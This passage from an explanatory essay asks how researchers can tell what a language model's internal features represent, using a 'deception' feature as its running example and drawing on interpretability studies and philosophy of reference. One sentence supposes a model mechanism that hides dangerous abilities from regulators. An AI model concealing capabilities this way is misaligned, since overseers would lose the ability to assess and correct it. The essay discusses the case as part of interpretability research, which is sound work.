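# Determining what a neural network's internal features represent from how they formed in training

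## Features, training and representation

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable values. An automatic procedure called training sets these values by running the program on examples. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, look inside a finished network for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to some inputs and influence the output. They give these features labels such as "magazine", "plural noun" or "deception". Whether a label is right depends on what the feature represents, which researchers usually judge from the finished network's behaviour. They can also study how the feature formed during training.

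Suppose researchers find that a feature in a language model activates when the text contains a lie, and they label it "deception". Further tests show that it also activates on a short story in which a character lies to her husband, and on some jokes but not others. The feature might represent the writer trying to make someone believe something false, false statements in general, lying as a topic, or a mismatch between what someone says and what the context suggests, which occurs in both lies and many jokes. Its responses to jokes are errors if it represents an attempt to mislead, but if it represents a mismatch, they are correct and the label is wrong.

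The choice matters because "deception" has a strict meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give the standard philosophical definition, which is intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve falsehoods without meeting this definition. Not every deceptive mechanism would be a reason for alarm, either. They imagine two mechanisms that conceal information, one that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. A developer would want to remove only the first.

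Loose labels are also a practical problem. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

### How training produces features

A network's weights are adjustable values that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. After training, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each input. A neuron is a unit that combines the numbers reaching it, according to its weights, to produce a single activation. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, at each token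 position, and that each layer adds its own contribution to the list.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The procedure needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. If θ stands for all the weights and L(θ) for the loss, one step of training is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

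The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The procedure moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, with η setting the size of the step, and then repeats this on new examples. The formula has no term for lying, so if a network ends up with a feature that responds to lies, it is because adjustments that improved the network's predictions happened to build one. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the network before a feature appeared and while it was forming.

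A pattern of activations across many neurons can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, a model has three neurons, and its average activations for cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list defines a direction. Multiplying it entry by entry with another list of activations and adding the results measures how far the other list points the same way. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.035.

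This method requires the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. As *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique of the method published at Stanford, explains, the underlying assumption is that networks store at least some features as overlapping directions, which the autoencoder can pull apart. In a common version, the autoencoder takes a list of activations x, computes a strength hᵢ for each entry in its dictionary, and produces the approximation

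x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ + c

where dᵢ is the direction belonging to entry i and c is a constant. Its own training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|)

The squared distance, or reconstruction term, penalises any difference between the approximation and the original. The other part, the sparsity term, penalises the use of many entries at once. A larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction. Again, nothing in the formula concerns meaning. The autoencoder produces directions and strengths, and people or other models label them afterwards. The result also depends on the experimenter's settings. For example, a larger dictionary may divide one broad feature into several narrower ones.

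### Neurons or directions

Researchers disagree about whether such learned directions are the right unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the single neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata rejected this explanation, which he had helped to establish, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The best-known mixed neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately)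 have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, also favour neurons, but for different reasons. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on seemingly unrelated prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

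These results make neurons look far more usable than most researchers had assumed, but the figures depend heavily on what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the cat-and-car neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common factor. That could be described as one meaning or two. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

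Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes another candidate, curved structures that no single neuron or straight direction captures, such as a loop on which a model arranges the days of the week. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network, since biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which is the real level.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so every neuron writes along its own direction. "Feature" can therefore refer to either a neuron or a learned direction, and the question of what it represents arises in the same way for both.

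### Vehicle, content and reference

The word "feature" has a more troublesome ambiguity, because it can mean something inside the network or something in its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, finds both uses in a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. Features there are "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features, including heads", which puts them in the picture. Williams recommends a distinction that philosophers already use between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed line is a vehicle and the course of the river is its content. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate vehicles, and a label such as "deception" is a hypothesis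 about what one of them represents.

The content of a representation includes the conditions under which it is correct. Content therefore differs from reference, which is the relation between a representation and the thing or property it is about. For example, two features could both refer to deception, with one representing that the writer of a text is deceiving the reader and the other that somebody described in the text is deceiving somebody. If both become active on the short story about the lying wife, the first is incorrect and the second is correct. A safety team that knew only that a feature refers to deception would not know which of the two it had found.

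### From correlation to representation

Discussions of features often conflate four claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a feature *correlates* with lies, meaning it is active more often or less often when a lie is present. A feature that fires on 6% of lies and 4% of honest statements meets this standard.

Lies can be *decoded* from the feature if its activity usefully predicts which new texts are lies. The feature just described is a poor predictor. On an equal mix of lies and honest statements, guessing "lie" only when it fires is right 51% of the time. If it fired on 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements, the same rule would be right 90% of the time. Even then, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful decoding does not show that the model represents the decoded property. The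 feature may track something else that often accompanies lies, or the network may never use the information.

Labels that computers generate and score have the same limit. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions of neurons predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage when the alternatives are random text. That is a good result, but random text makes the test easy. The description "deception" could pass even if the neuron responded to any discussion of lying, because few random passages discuss lying.

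A still stronger claim is that the feature *causally affects* behaviour about lies. Researchers test this by changing the feature's activity while leaving the rest of the computation in place. If the model then tells more lies, the feature has an effect, but according to Joshi and colleagues this shows only that intervening at that point changes behaviour under the tested conditions. A feature for fictional dialogue might have the same effect by moving the model into a style of writing in which characters lie.

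If a feature *represents* lies, rather than merely correlating with them, it can misrepresent. Suppose it fires on 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements. These are just firing rates unless the feature represents lies, in which case each firing on an honest statement is an error, and the feature still represents lies even then. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that usually responds to dogs but that a horse triggers in poor light. To call this an error, one needs a reason to say that the state represents dogs, rather than dogs or badly lit horses. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

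How often a feature fires on something does not determine whether those firings are errors. A smoke alarm in a small kitchen may sound for burnt toast more often than for fire, but those are still false alarms because its makers built it to detect fire. Nobody built the "deception" feature to detect anything in particular, so when it fires on a joke, either the feature has misrepresented the joke or the researchers have mislabelled the feature.

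### Two claims about the past

How a feature formed in training could matter to what it represents in two ways. The evidential claim is that a feature's origins can help us find out what it represents, beyond what we can learn from its present behaviour and connections. The constitutive claim is that a feature's origins are part of what makes it represent what it does. If the constitutive claim is true, two features could have exactly the same present behaviour and connections and still represent different things. Classical versions of teleosemantics, a family of theories that derive content from function, support a claim of this kind.

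The past can be evidence of what something represents without helping to determine it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that what an unmarked gauge on a boat indicates depends only on which tank its sensor is in today. The builder's drawings are good evidence that the gauge shows the fuel level, but they do not make it do so. If a mechanic had moved the sensor to the water tank, the gauge would now indicate the water level, whatever the drawings showed. By contrast, a photograph of one of two identical twins is a picture of Anna because Anna stood in front of the camera. This is true even if nobody remembers or recorded which twin was there, but in that case nobody can use the event to find out who is in the picture.

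When a company publishes a network's final weights but no checkpoints or training data, outsiders cannot observe how its features formed. Checkpoints can provide useful information about that history. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". In the final network, "iy" and "do it yourself" look like an arbitrary pair, but the intermediate step explains why they share a neuron. Someone who believes that a feature's content depends entirely on what it does now can accept this explanation and treat the history as evidence about the feature. To support the constitutive claim, that history helps determine what a feature represents, one would need a reason to think that the same neuron, with the same present behaviour and connections but a different past, would have represented something else.

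## Why behaviour alone leaves the meaning open

Investigating how a feature formed is worthwhile only if studying the finished network leaves the feature's meaning undecided. Researchers can observe the network's outputs, record which inputs make the feature fire, and delete or amplify it to see what changes. The "deception" feature is a useful test case because it could represent an attempt to mislead, false statements, lying as a topic, or a mismatch with the context.

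### What the network outputs

Suppose a language model reads short stories and correctly names the character who is lying. The network must have some usable information about lying. But its answers don't show which feature carries that information, or whether any single feature does, so all four readings of the "deception" feature remain possible.

Networks can also compute the same output in different ways. For example, two networks might each take a pair of statements and output "yes" when exactly one is true. The first has a unit for "at least one is true" and a unit for "both are true", and it outputs "yes" when only the "at least one" unit is on. The second has a unit for "only the left statement is true" and a unit for "only the right statement is true", and it outputs "yes" when either is on. The two networks always give the same output, but only the first has a unit for "both are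 true".

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether something similar happens in networks with different training histories. Mutlu trained pairs of small image networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order. A pair counted as matched once both networks classified at least 97% of test images correctly and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates of this shared training.

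To compare the networks internally, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two sets of activations arrange the same images in the same way. Let X and Y be tables of activations from the two networks, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Mutlu averaged it over two layers and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139 and disagreed on about 3% of images. In a separate run of five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates. With so few pairs, Mutlu does not claim that the difference grows over time,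 only that it showed no sign of disappearing. It also appeared when both stages of the earlier training used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated.

These are small networks on an easy task, and they behaved differently despite their matched accuracy. After 10,000 shared updates, the two groups misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of images and disagreed on 2.7%, which suggests that most of their mistakes fell on different images. Someone with a full record of the outputs could therefore tell the networks apart. Mutlu also did not compare networks that learned the tasks in the same order but differed in some minor way, such as the sequence of images within a task. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 0.139 comes from task order.

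Two networks can also represent the same content with differently arranged activations. Suppose each has a feature for loops and a feature for straight strokes, which vary independently. In one network the two features vary by the same amount, and in the other the loop feature is twice as strong as the stroke feature. CKA is then 5/√34, or about 0.86, which gives a score of 0.14, almost exactly Mutlu's average, even though both networks represent loops and strokes. Mutlu also trained new classifiers on the internal activations of each network. With 500 labelled examples per digit, their accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average, so information about the digits was about equally accessible in the networks.

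The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to a network's internals. It does not support the constitutive claim, because the paired networks differ in their present activity. Someone who thinks content depends only on the present could explain any difference in what the networks represent by that activity, without appealing to their past.

### Which features there are to interpret

Looking inside a single network does not settle what its features are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of activation data from the same language models. They checked whether the smaller runs found the same features as a reference run on 500 million tokens. Each feature has a direction that the autoencoder uses to detect it and a direction that it writes back. The researchers matched features between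 two autoencoders twice, once by each kind of direction. They counted a feature as recovered if both methods chose the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

For one common type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features passed this test with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. An older type did better, with the share rising from 28% to 47%. Yet the autoencoders trained on little data reconstructed the network's activations almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the features another researcher would find.

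The weaker matches also had different labels. In one pair, the small run's feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its match in the reference run responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

More data would not remove the problem entirely. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues, also cited there, found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and fall within groups of directions that do recur. The autoencoders may therefore be dividing the same space in different ways. Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can score about equally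 well on the training objective, so a good score does not single one out. If the "deception" direction appears in only one dictionary, it may have no stable meaning, even if the region around it has something to do with lying. Neurons do not have this problem, because the network's design determines which neurons there are.

### What makes a feature fire

Once researchers have settled on a feature, they can rule out many labels by checking when it fires. If the "deception" feature does not fire on honest mistakes, it probably does not represent false statements in general. If it does not fire on an essay about perjury, it probably does not represent lying as a topic either. But these conclusions assume that the feature works properly, and a feature for false statements might fail to fire on honest mistakes.

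The examples that make a feature fire are also a better guide to some meanings than to others. *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) contrasts "red" with "bachelor". People agree that "red" applies when they see something red, and a few examples reveal the pattern. They agree that "bachelor" applies when they see a friend they know to be unmarried, so the faces that prompt agreement share no visible trait and differ from speaker to speaker. Deception is closer to "bachelor", because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

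Quine's better-known argument concerns a word whose pattern is easy to see. A linguist is translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter, and the speakers agree to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" seems the obvious translation. The argument against treating the matter as settled runs as follows:

1. The linguist's evidence is which situations would prompt speakers to agree or disagree with "Gavagai".
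2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage of a rabbit's life.
3. Speakers would therefore agree in the same situations whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits, attached rabbit parts or rabbit stages.
4. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it.
5. The question "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help, but only if the linguist already knew which local expression means "the same".
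6. The evidence therefore does not determine what the word refers to.

Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks the question in step 5, and the speaker says yes. If the local expression means "is the same as", then "gavagai" cannot refer to attached parts, since an ear is not a foot. But if it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about parts would also say yes. Quine argues that a translator can always make such compensating changes elsewhere in the language. More examples would not settle the meaning, because step 1 already covers every possible situation, including ones that never occur.

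One reply is to interpret speakers charitably, preferring translations on which they are mostly sensible and mostly right. Quine accepts this for logic, where a translation that makes people assert obvious contradictions is probably wrong. However, charity does not settle whether speakers mean rabbits or rabbit parts, because they are right equally often on both readings.

Another reply is that "rabbit" is the simpler and more natural meaning. Quine agrees that a linguist will choose it, but says the linguist is assuming that the speakers, like us, have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he thought this choice had no objective basis, although working linguists do have further ways to narrow the options. We have less reason to assume that a language model is like us, because it has not learned about rabbits by seeing, chasing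 or counting them.

Basing meaning on causation instead of translation does not help much. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan observes that the causal and functional relations proposed as the basis of meaning connect a mental state to stages of cows as well as to cows. Training data has the same problem, since every text about rabbits is also about things with rabbit parts. A feature's training history is therefore unlikely to resolve the indeterminacy Quine described. Quine would not have expected it to, because he held that a claim about what a word refers to means only that a certain translation fits all the observable behaviour (*Quine's Indeterminacy*, 2014). On this view, there is no hidden fact for further evidence to uncover.

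For most practical purposes, this indeterminacy does not matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* separates Quine's argument about reference, which includes the "gavagai" example, from his argument about the translation of whole sentences. The sentence "Gavagai" still means roughly that a rabbit is there. Likewise, a feature for lies and a feature for stages of lies would be correct on exactly the same inputs, so a safety team could use either.

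### When a firing is an error

The disjunction problem is more serious in practice because it affects which firings are errors. Suppose a "horse" state in a brain or a network also fires when a cow appears in the dark. The problem arises from a simple causal theory of representation:

1. A state represents whatever causes it.
2. Horses cause the state, and so do cows at night.
3. The state therefore represents "horse or cow at night".
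4. A cow at night is a horse or a cow at night, so the state is correct when the cow triggers it.
5. The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers the state, so it can never be wrong.

Since representations can be wrong, a causal theory needs a reason to count some causes and not others. If a state fires for horses and also for cows at night, charity makes the problem worse, because it favours "horse or cow at night", the reading that makes the state always right. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about applying this problem to neural networks, one speaker points out that a horse feature that sometimes fires by mistake would look to researchers like a feature with several unrelated meanings. Estimates of how many neurons have a single meaning therefore depend partly on which firings are mistakes.

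Counting only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, still leaves its meaning open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out several difficulties with this approach. Even in good light, a horse triggers the state by way of a pattern on the retina, so the theory does not explain why the state represents the horse rather than the pattern. It also does not explain why the state should keep the same meaning in bad light. For the "deception" feature, someone would have to decide which texts count as normal, and the text a language model ordinarily processes includes jokes and fiction.

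Robert Rupert's "best test" theory says that, leaving aside what a person means to refer to, a basic mental term for a natural kind refers to whichever natural kind triggers it most efficiently, meaning on the largest share of encounters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind triggers a term on four of six encounters, a second on three of three, and a third on one of four. The term refers to the second kind, even though the first triggers it more often. "Horse or cow at night" is not a natural kind, so it is not a candidate. But a child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and the theory might then give the wrong answer. The same problem could arise for a "deception" feature that fired more reliably on discussions of lying than on lies. It is also unclear whether deception is a natural kind, as the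 theory requires.

Jerry Fodor offered a solution that does not rely on the past. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, the state represents horses if horses cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because horses do. Cows at night trigger the state because they look like horses. If horses could no longer trigger it, cows should no longer trigger it either, but horses should still trigger it if better night vision stopped cows from doing so. Fodor required this dependence to hold at a single time, because a merely historical version would have the absurd result that a trained dog's salivation means food, since a bell causes it only because food did so earlier.

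Researchers could look for this pattern in a network by altering its weights, but the theory has problems that such an experiment would not solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that an electrode could trigger the state directly, whether or not horses could. A researcher can easily do the equivalent in a network by setting the feature's activation to any value. The theory also needs to explain why the connection with cows depends on the connection with horses. If the explanation is that the state means "horse" and cows resemble horses, it assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

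### What changing a feature does

Deleting or amplifying a feature tests whether the rest of the network uses it. This can reveal effects that the firing profile doesn't show, as with the neuron that promotes the word "John". It can also rule out labels that fit the profile. If amplifying the "deception" feature makes a model tell lies but not write about lying, the feature is less likely to represent lying as a topic.

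Effects also offer a reply to the disjunction problem. In a comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a reader argues that firing on a cow at night is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. Someone who confidently expects the light to show a horse is wrong if it shows a cow. But someone who gives even odds to brown fur and to black and white patches may have a concept of "horse or cow at night".

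A similar test could work on the "deception" feature when it fires on a joke. If the feature raises the probability of text in which the listener is fooled, but the listener laughs, there is some reason to call the firing an error. If it leaves laughter just as likely, the "mismatch" reading fits better. This is probably the best case for settling a feature's meaning from its current behaviour, since the text itself provides a standard for correct prediction. But a bad prediction could come from another part of the network, and the test couldn't distinguish two readings that lead to the same predictions.

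Experiments of this kind also support less than researchers often suggest. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction that reliably changes behaviour may combine several concepts, and that other directions might work as well. The same applies to circuits, which are groups of components identified as carrying out a task. Even if altering a circuit changes the behaviour, another circuit in the same network may be able to do the same, so the first may not be the only mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the method had established. They recommend checking whether an effect carries over to different kinds of text and leaves unrelated behaviour alone, which would exclude many accidental effects.

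Some rival meanings would pass even these checks. Many language models receive only text, so a lie can affect the "deception" feature only through the words. The feature might represent that the writer is lying, or only that the text is of a kind that liars produce. Both readings fit the same firings and effects. But if the feature fires on an honest text that sounds deceitful, it is wrong only if it represents that the writer is lying.

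The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system limited to text could never represent what the words refer to. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). An octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. Bender and Koller's intuition is that the octopus still has no way to represent the coconuts the islanders write about.

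### Reinterpreting everything at once

Williams considers whether the structure of a network's activations could link them to the world. In several language models, for example, words for similar colours produce similar activations, so the pattern of activations partly matches the pattern of colours. But a pattern can match many things, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam based a general argument about reference on this fact.

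Suppose a world contains three objects: two cats named Tom and Kit, and a cherry. Tom chases Kit, and nothing else chases anything. Now suppose we replace Tom with Kit, Kit with the cherry, and the cherry with Tom everywhere in the interpretation of the language.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Kit |
| "Kit" | Kit | the cherry |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | Tom |
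| "is a cat" | true of Tom and Kit | true of Kit and the cherry |
| "chases" | holds from Tom to Kit | holds from Kit to the cherry |

"Tom is a cat" is still true, because "Tom" now refers to Kit and "is a cat" is true of Kit. "Tom chases Kit" is also true, because "chases" now holds from Kit to the cherry. "The cherry is a cat" is still false, because "the cherry" now refers to Tom and "is a cat" is no longer true of Tom. In general, if π is the replacement rule, a name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that was true of the objects in a set S is now true of the set of objects π(y) with y in S. Since π never sends two objects to the same object, x is in S exactly when π(x) is in the new set, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

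Putnam's argument uses this result as follows:

1. If anything fixes what our words refer to, it does so by making our whole body of accepted sentences true.
2. For any interpretation that makes those sentences true, a shuffled interpretation does so too.
3. Adding a sentence such as "words refer to the things that cause us to use them" does not help, because one can shuffle the meanings of "refer" and "cause" as well.
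4. Nothing therefore fixes what our words refer to.

PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam did not accept this conclusion. He offered it as a reason to reject metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is a certain way independently of how we describe it.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, rejects the first premise. He accepts that descriptions can fix the reference of new words one at a time. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the other words in the description already refer to something. The method fails only when someone uses it to give meaning to the entire vocabulary at once. Similarly, if researchers already know what most features in a network represent, the connections of an unknown feature can narrow down its content. If they know only how the features connect to each other, they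 could shuffle all the labels and the connections would fit just as well. In an image network, they can also check which pictures make a feature fire, and they would detect the shuffling if, for example, the feature labelled "cherry" didn't fire for a photograph of a cherry.

Lewis also answers the third premise. If reference depends on causes, then what a word refers to depends on what actually caused us to use it, not on whether the sentence "reference depends on causes" comes out true on some interpretation. So if Tom caused people to start using "Tom", the name refers to Tom, however someone reinterprets the word "cause".

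His own preferred constraint is that the best interpretation uses natural groupings as far as it can. Tom and Kit form a more natural group than Kit and the cherry. Applied to features, this constraint would favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night" and, for the mixed neuron in InceptionV1, "V shape" over "cat face or car front". But what seems natural to a person may not be what a network has learned to distinguish. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers who look only for structure that people find interpretable could miss structure that affects the model's behaviour.

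For structural matches like the one with colours, Iwan Williams proposes a different restriction. A match counts only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active in particular places, and the connections between the cells match the distances between those places. In models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this match to find a short route to a goal, which gives a reason to say that the cells represent places and not some other set of things with the same pattern. A language model's activations might match colours only because they match something else with a similar structure, such as the way people use colour words. Williams considers it an open empirical question whether text-only models use such matches in a way that explains their success.

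Lewis notes that many philosophers would look for the missing constraint in the causal chains that lead from things in the world to the people who refer to them. On a purely causal theory, what "Tom" refers to depends on which cat started the chain. Lewis thinks such theories often work, though less reliably than their supporters believe, and he would rather include causes among the descriptions that fix reference.

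## Theories on which the past fixes reference

If a network's present behaviour and connections don't settle what a feature represents, its past might. Three kinds of theory hold that the past fixes what a word or an inner state is about, rather than just providing evidence of it. On the causal-historical theory of names, the first naming of a thing and speakers' later passing on of the name fix what the name refers to. On Fred Dretske's learning-period theory, only the period in which the learner acquired the state matters. On teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on the past useful effects that led selection or learning to keep the state, or to keep the systems that produce or use it.

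An invented history of the "deception" feature helps to compare these theories. Suppose the feature forms while a language model is training on novels, and at first fires only on lies. When jokes appear in the training text, it fires on some of those too. A mismatch between a statement and its context triggers it in both cases. When it fires, later layers of the network predict that somebody will be fooled. This improves the model's predictions when a character is lying and makes them slightly worse when a character is joking, but lies are common enough that training keeps the feature.

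### The first naming and the chain of speakers

On an older view, a name refers to whatever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued against this view with an invented case. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man named Schmidt did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the older view, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they are plainly talking about Gödel and are wrong about what he did.

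Kripke's alternative has four steps:

1. Someone gives a thing a name, by pointing to it or describing it.
2. Other people hear the name and pass it on.
3. Each person who learns the name intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from.
4. A later speaker who uses the name refers to the thing at the start of the chain.

Step 3 is included because some causal links do not preserve reference. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, their use of the name for the pet is causally connected to the emperor but does not refer to him. The speaker's memory of the chain does not affect reference. In another of Kripke's cases, a man learned "Cicero" from people who were discussing the Roman orator, and he still refers to the orator even though he believes he learned the name from someone who uses it for a German spy.

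This theory easily explains mistakes, because a chain can lead back to a person about whom the speaker believes nothing true. But the speaker's present state may not reveal whom the speaker is talking about. Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible* that even a full record of the speaker's life might not be enough, since the chain may have begun before the speaker was born.

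### Names that change their reference

Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that a name can come to refer to something new even if nobody means to rename anything. His example was "Madagascar". *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a simplified history of the name. Until the thirteenth century it referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo learned it from sailors and intended to use it as they did, but he came to believe the place was an island, and his *Travels* spread the mistake. European mapmakers then drew a large island and labelled it "Madagascar". When the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached a large island around 1500, he took it to be the one on his map. (In fact, Dias first called it Saint Lawrence, and the name "Madagascar" came later.) Every link in this chain meets Kripke's condition and the chain leads back to the mainland, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the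 island. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century.

Kripke answered that speakers' present intention to refer to the island overrides the distant link to the earlier use. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, gives an answer that doesn't rely on such intentions. He uses "grounding" for an event in which someone perceives a thing and applies a name to it. The first naming is a grounding, but people usually ground a name in its bearer many more times. If they begin to ground it in something else, the pattern of groundings changes, and eventually the reference does too. Devitt also drops step 3. He thinks people pick up names by a largely unconscious process and don't need to have any thoughts about where a name came from.

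Michaelson objects that Devitt's theory makes a name's reference depend on which thing it has been grounded in most, without giving a rule for counting the groundings. Suppose people have grounded a name in the mainland 300 times and start to ground it in the island 50 times a year. If all groundings count equally, the island's total matches the mainland's after six years. If each new grounding counts five times as much, this takes less than 15 months. Until the reference switches, Devitt's theory implies that sailors who live on the island and use the name to talk about it are saying false things about the mainland.

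Michaelson prefers the view that Dias's first use of the name accidentally started a new practice if other people went on to use it for the island, and was merely a mistake if they did not. Similarly, a Louis Armstrong recording counts as the first scat music only because a style of singing later grew out of it. If features worked like this, a complete record of training up to a checkpoint might not be enough to establish what a feature referred to at that checkpoint, because the answer could depend on later training.

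### Which aspect of a thing receives the name

A person who points to an elephant and introduces a new word is in causal contact with something that is at once an elephant, a mammal, a grey thing and a loud thing. A theory on which the past fixes reference has to explain why the speaker named the animal as an elephant and not as a mammal. This difficulty is called the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", and Papic (2024) examines it in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*.

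Max Deutsch has offered a purely causal solution. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat is responsible and the acidity is not. In the same way, Deutsch argues, the animal's being an elephant caused the act of naming and its loudness did not. Papic spells out this idea with a test. A property F of the cause is relevant to the effect if

without F, the effect would not have occurred.

Too many properties pass this test. The beaker's shape and the thickness of the glass also contributed to the break. Several causes can together explain why the glass broke, but a word must have a single meaning. Devitt and Kim Sterelny instead require the person to have a type of thing in mind, such as a species of animal, which rules out greyness and loudness. But this brings back some of the description theory, and with it the problem of people who name things they badly misunderstand.

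### An equivalent of naming in training

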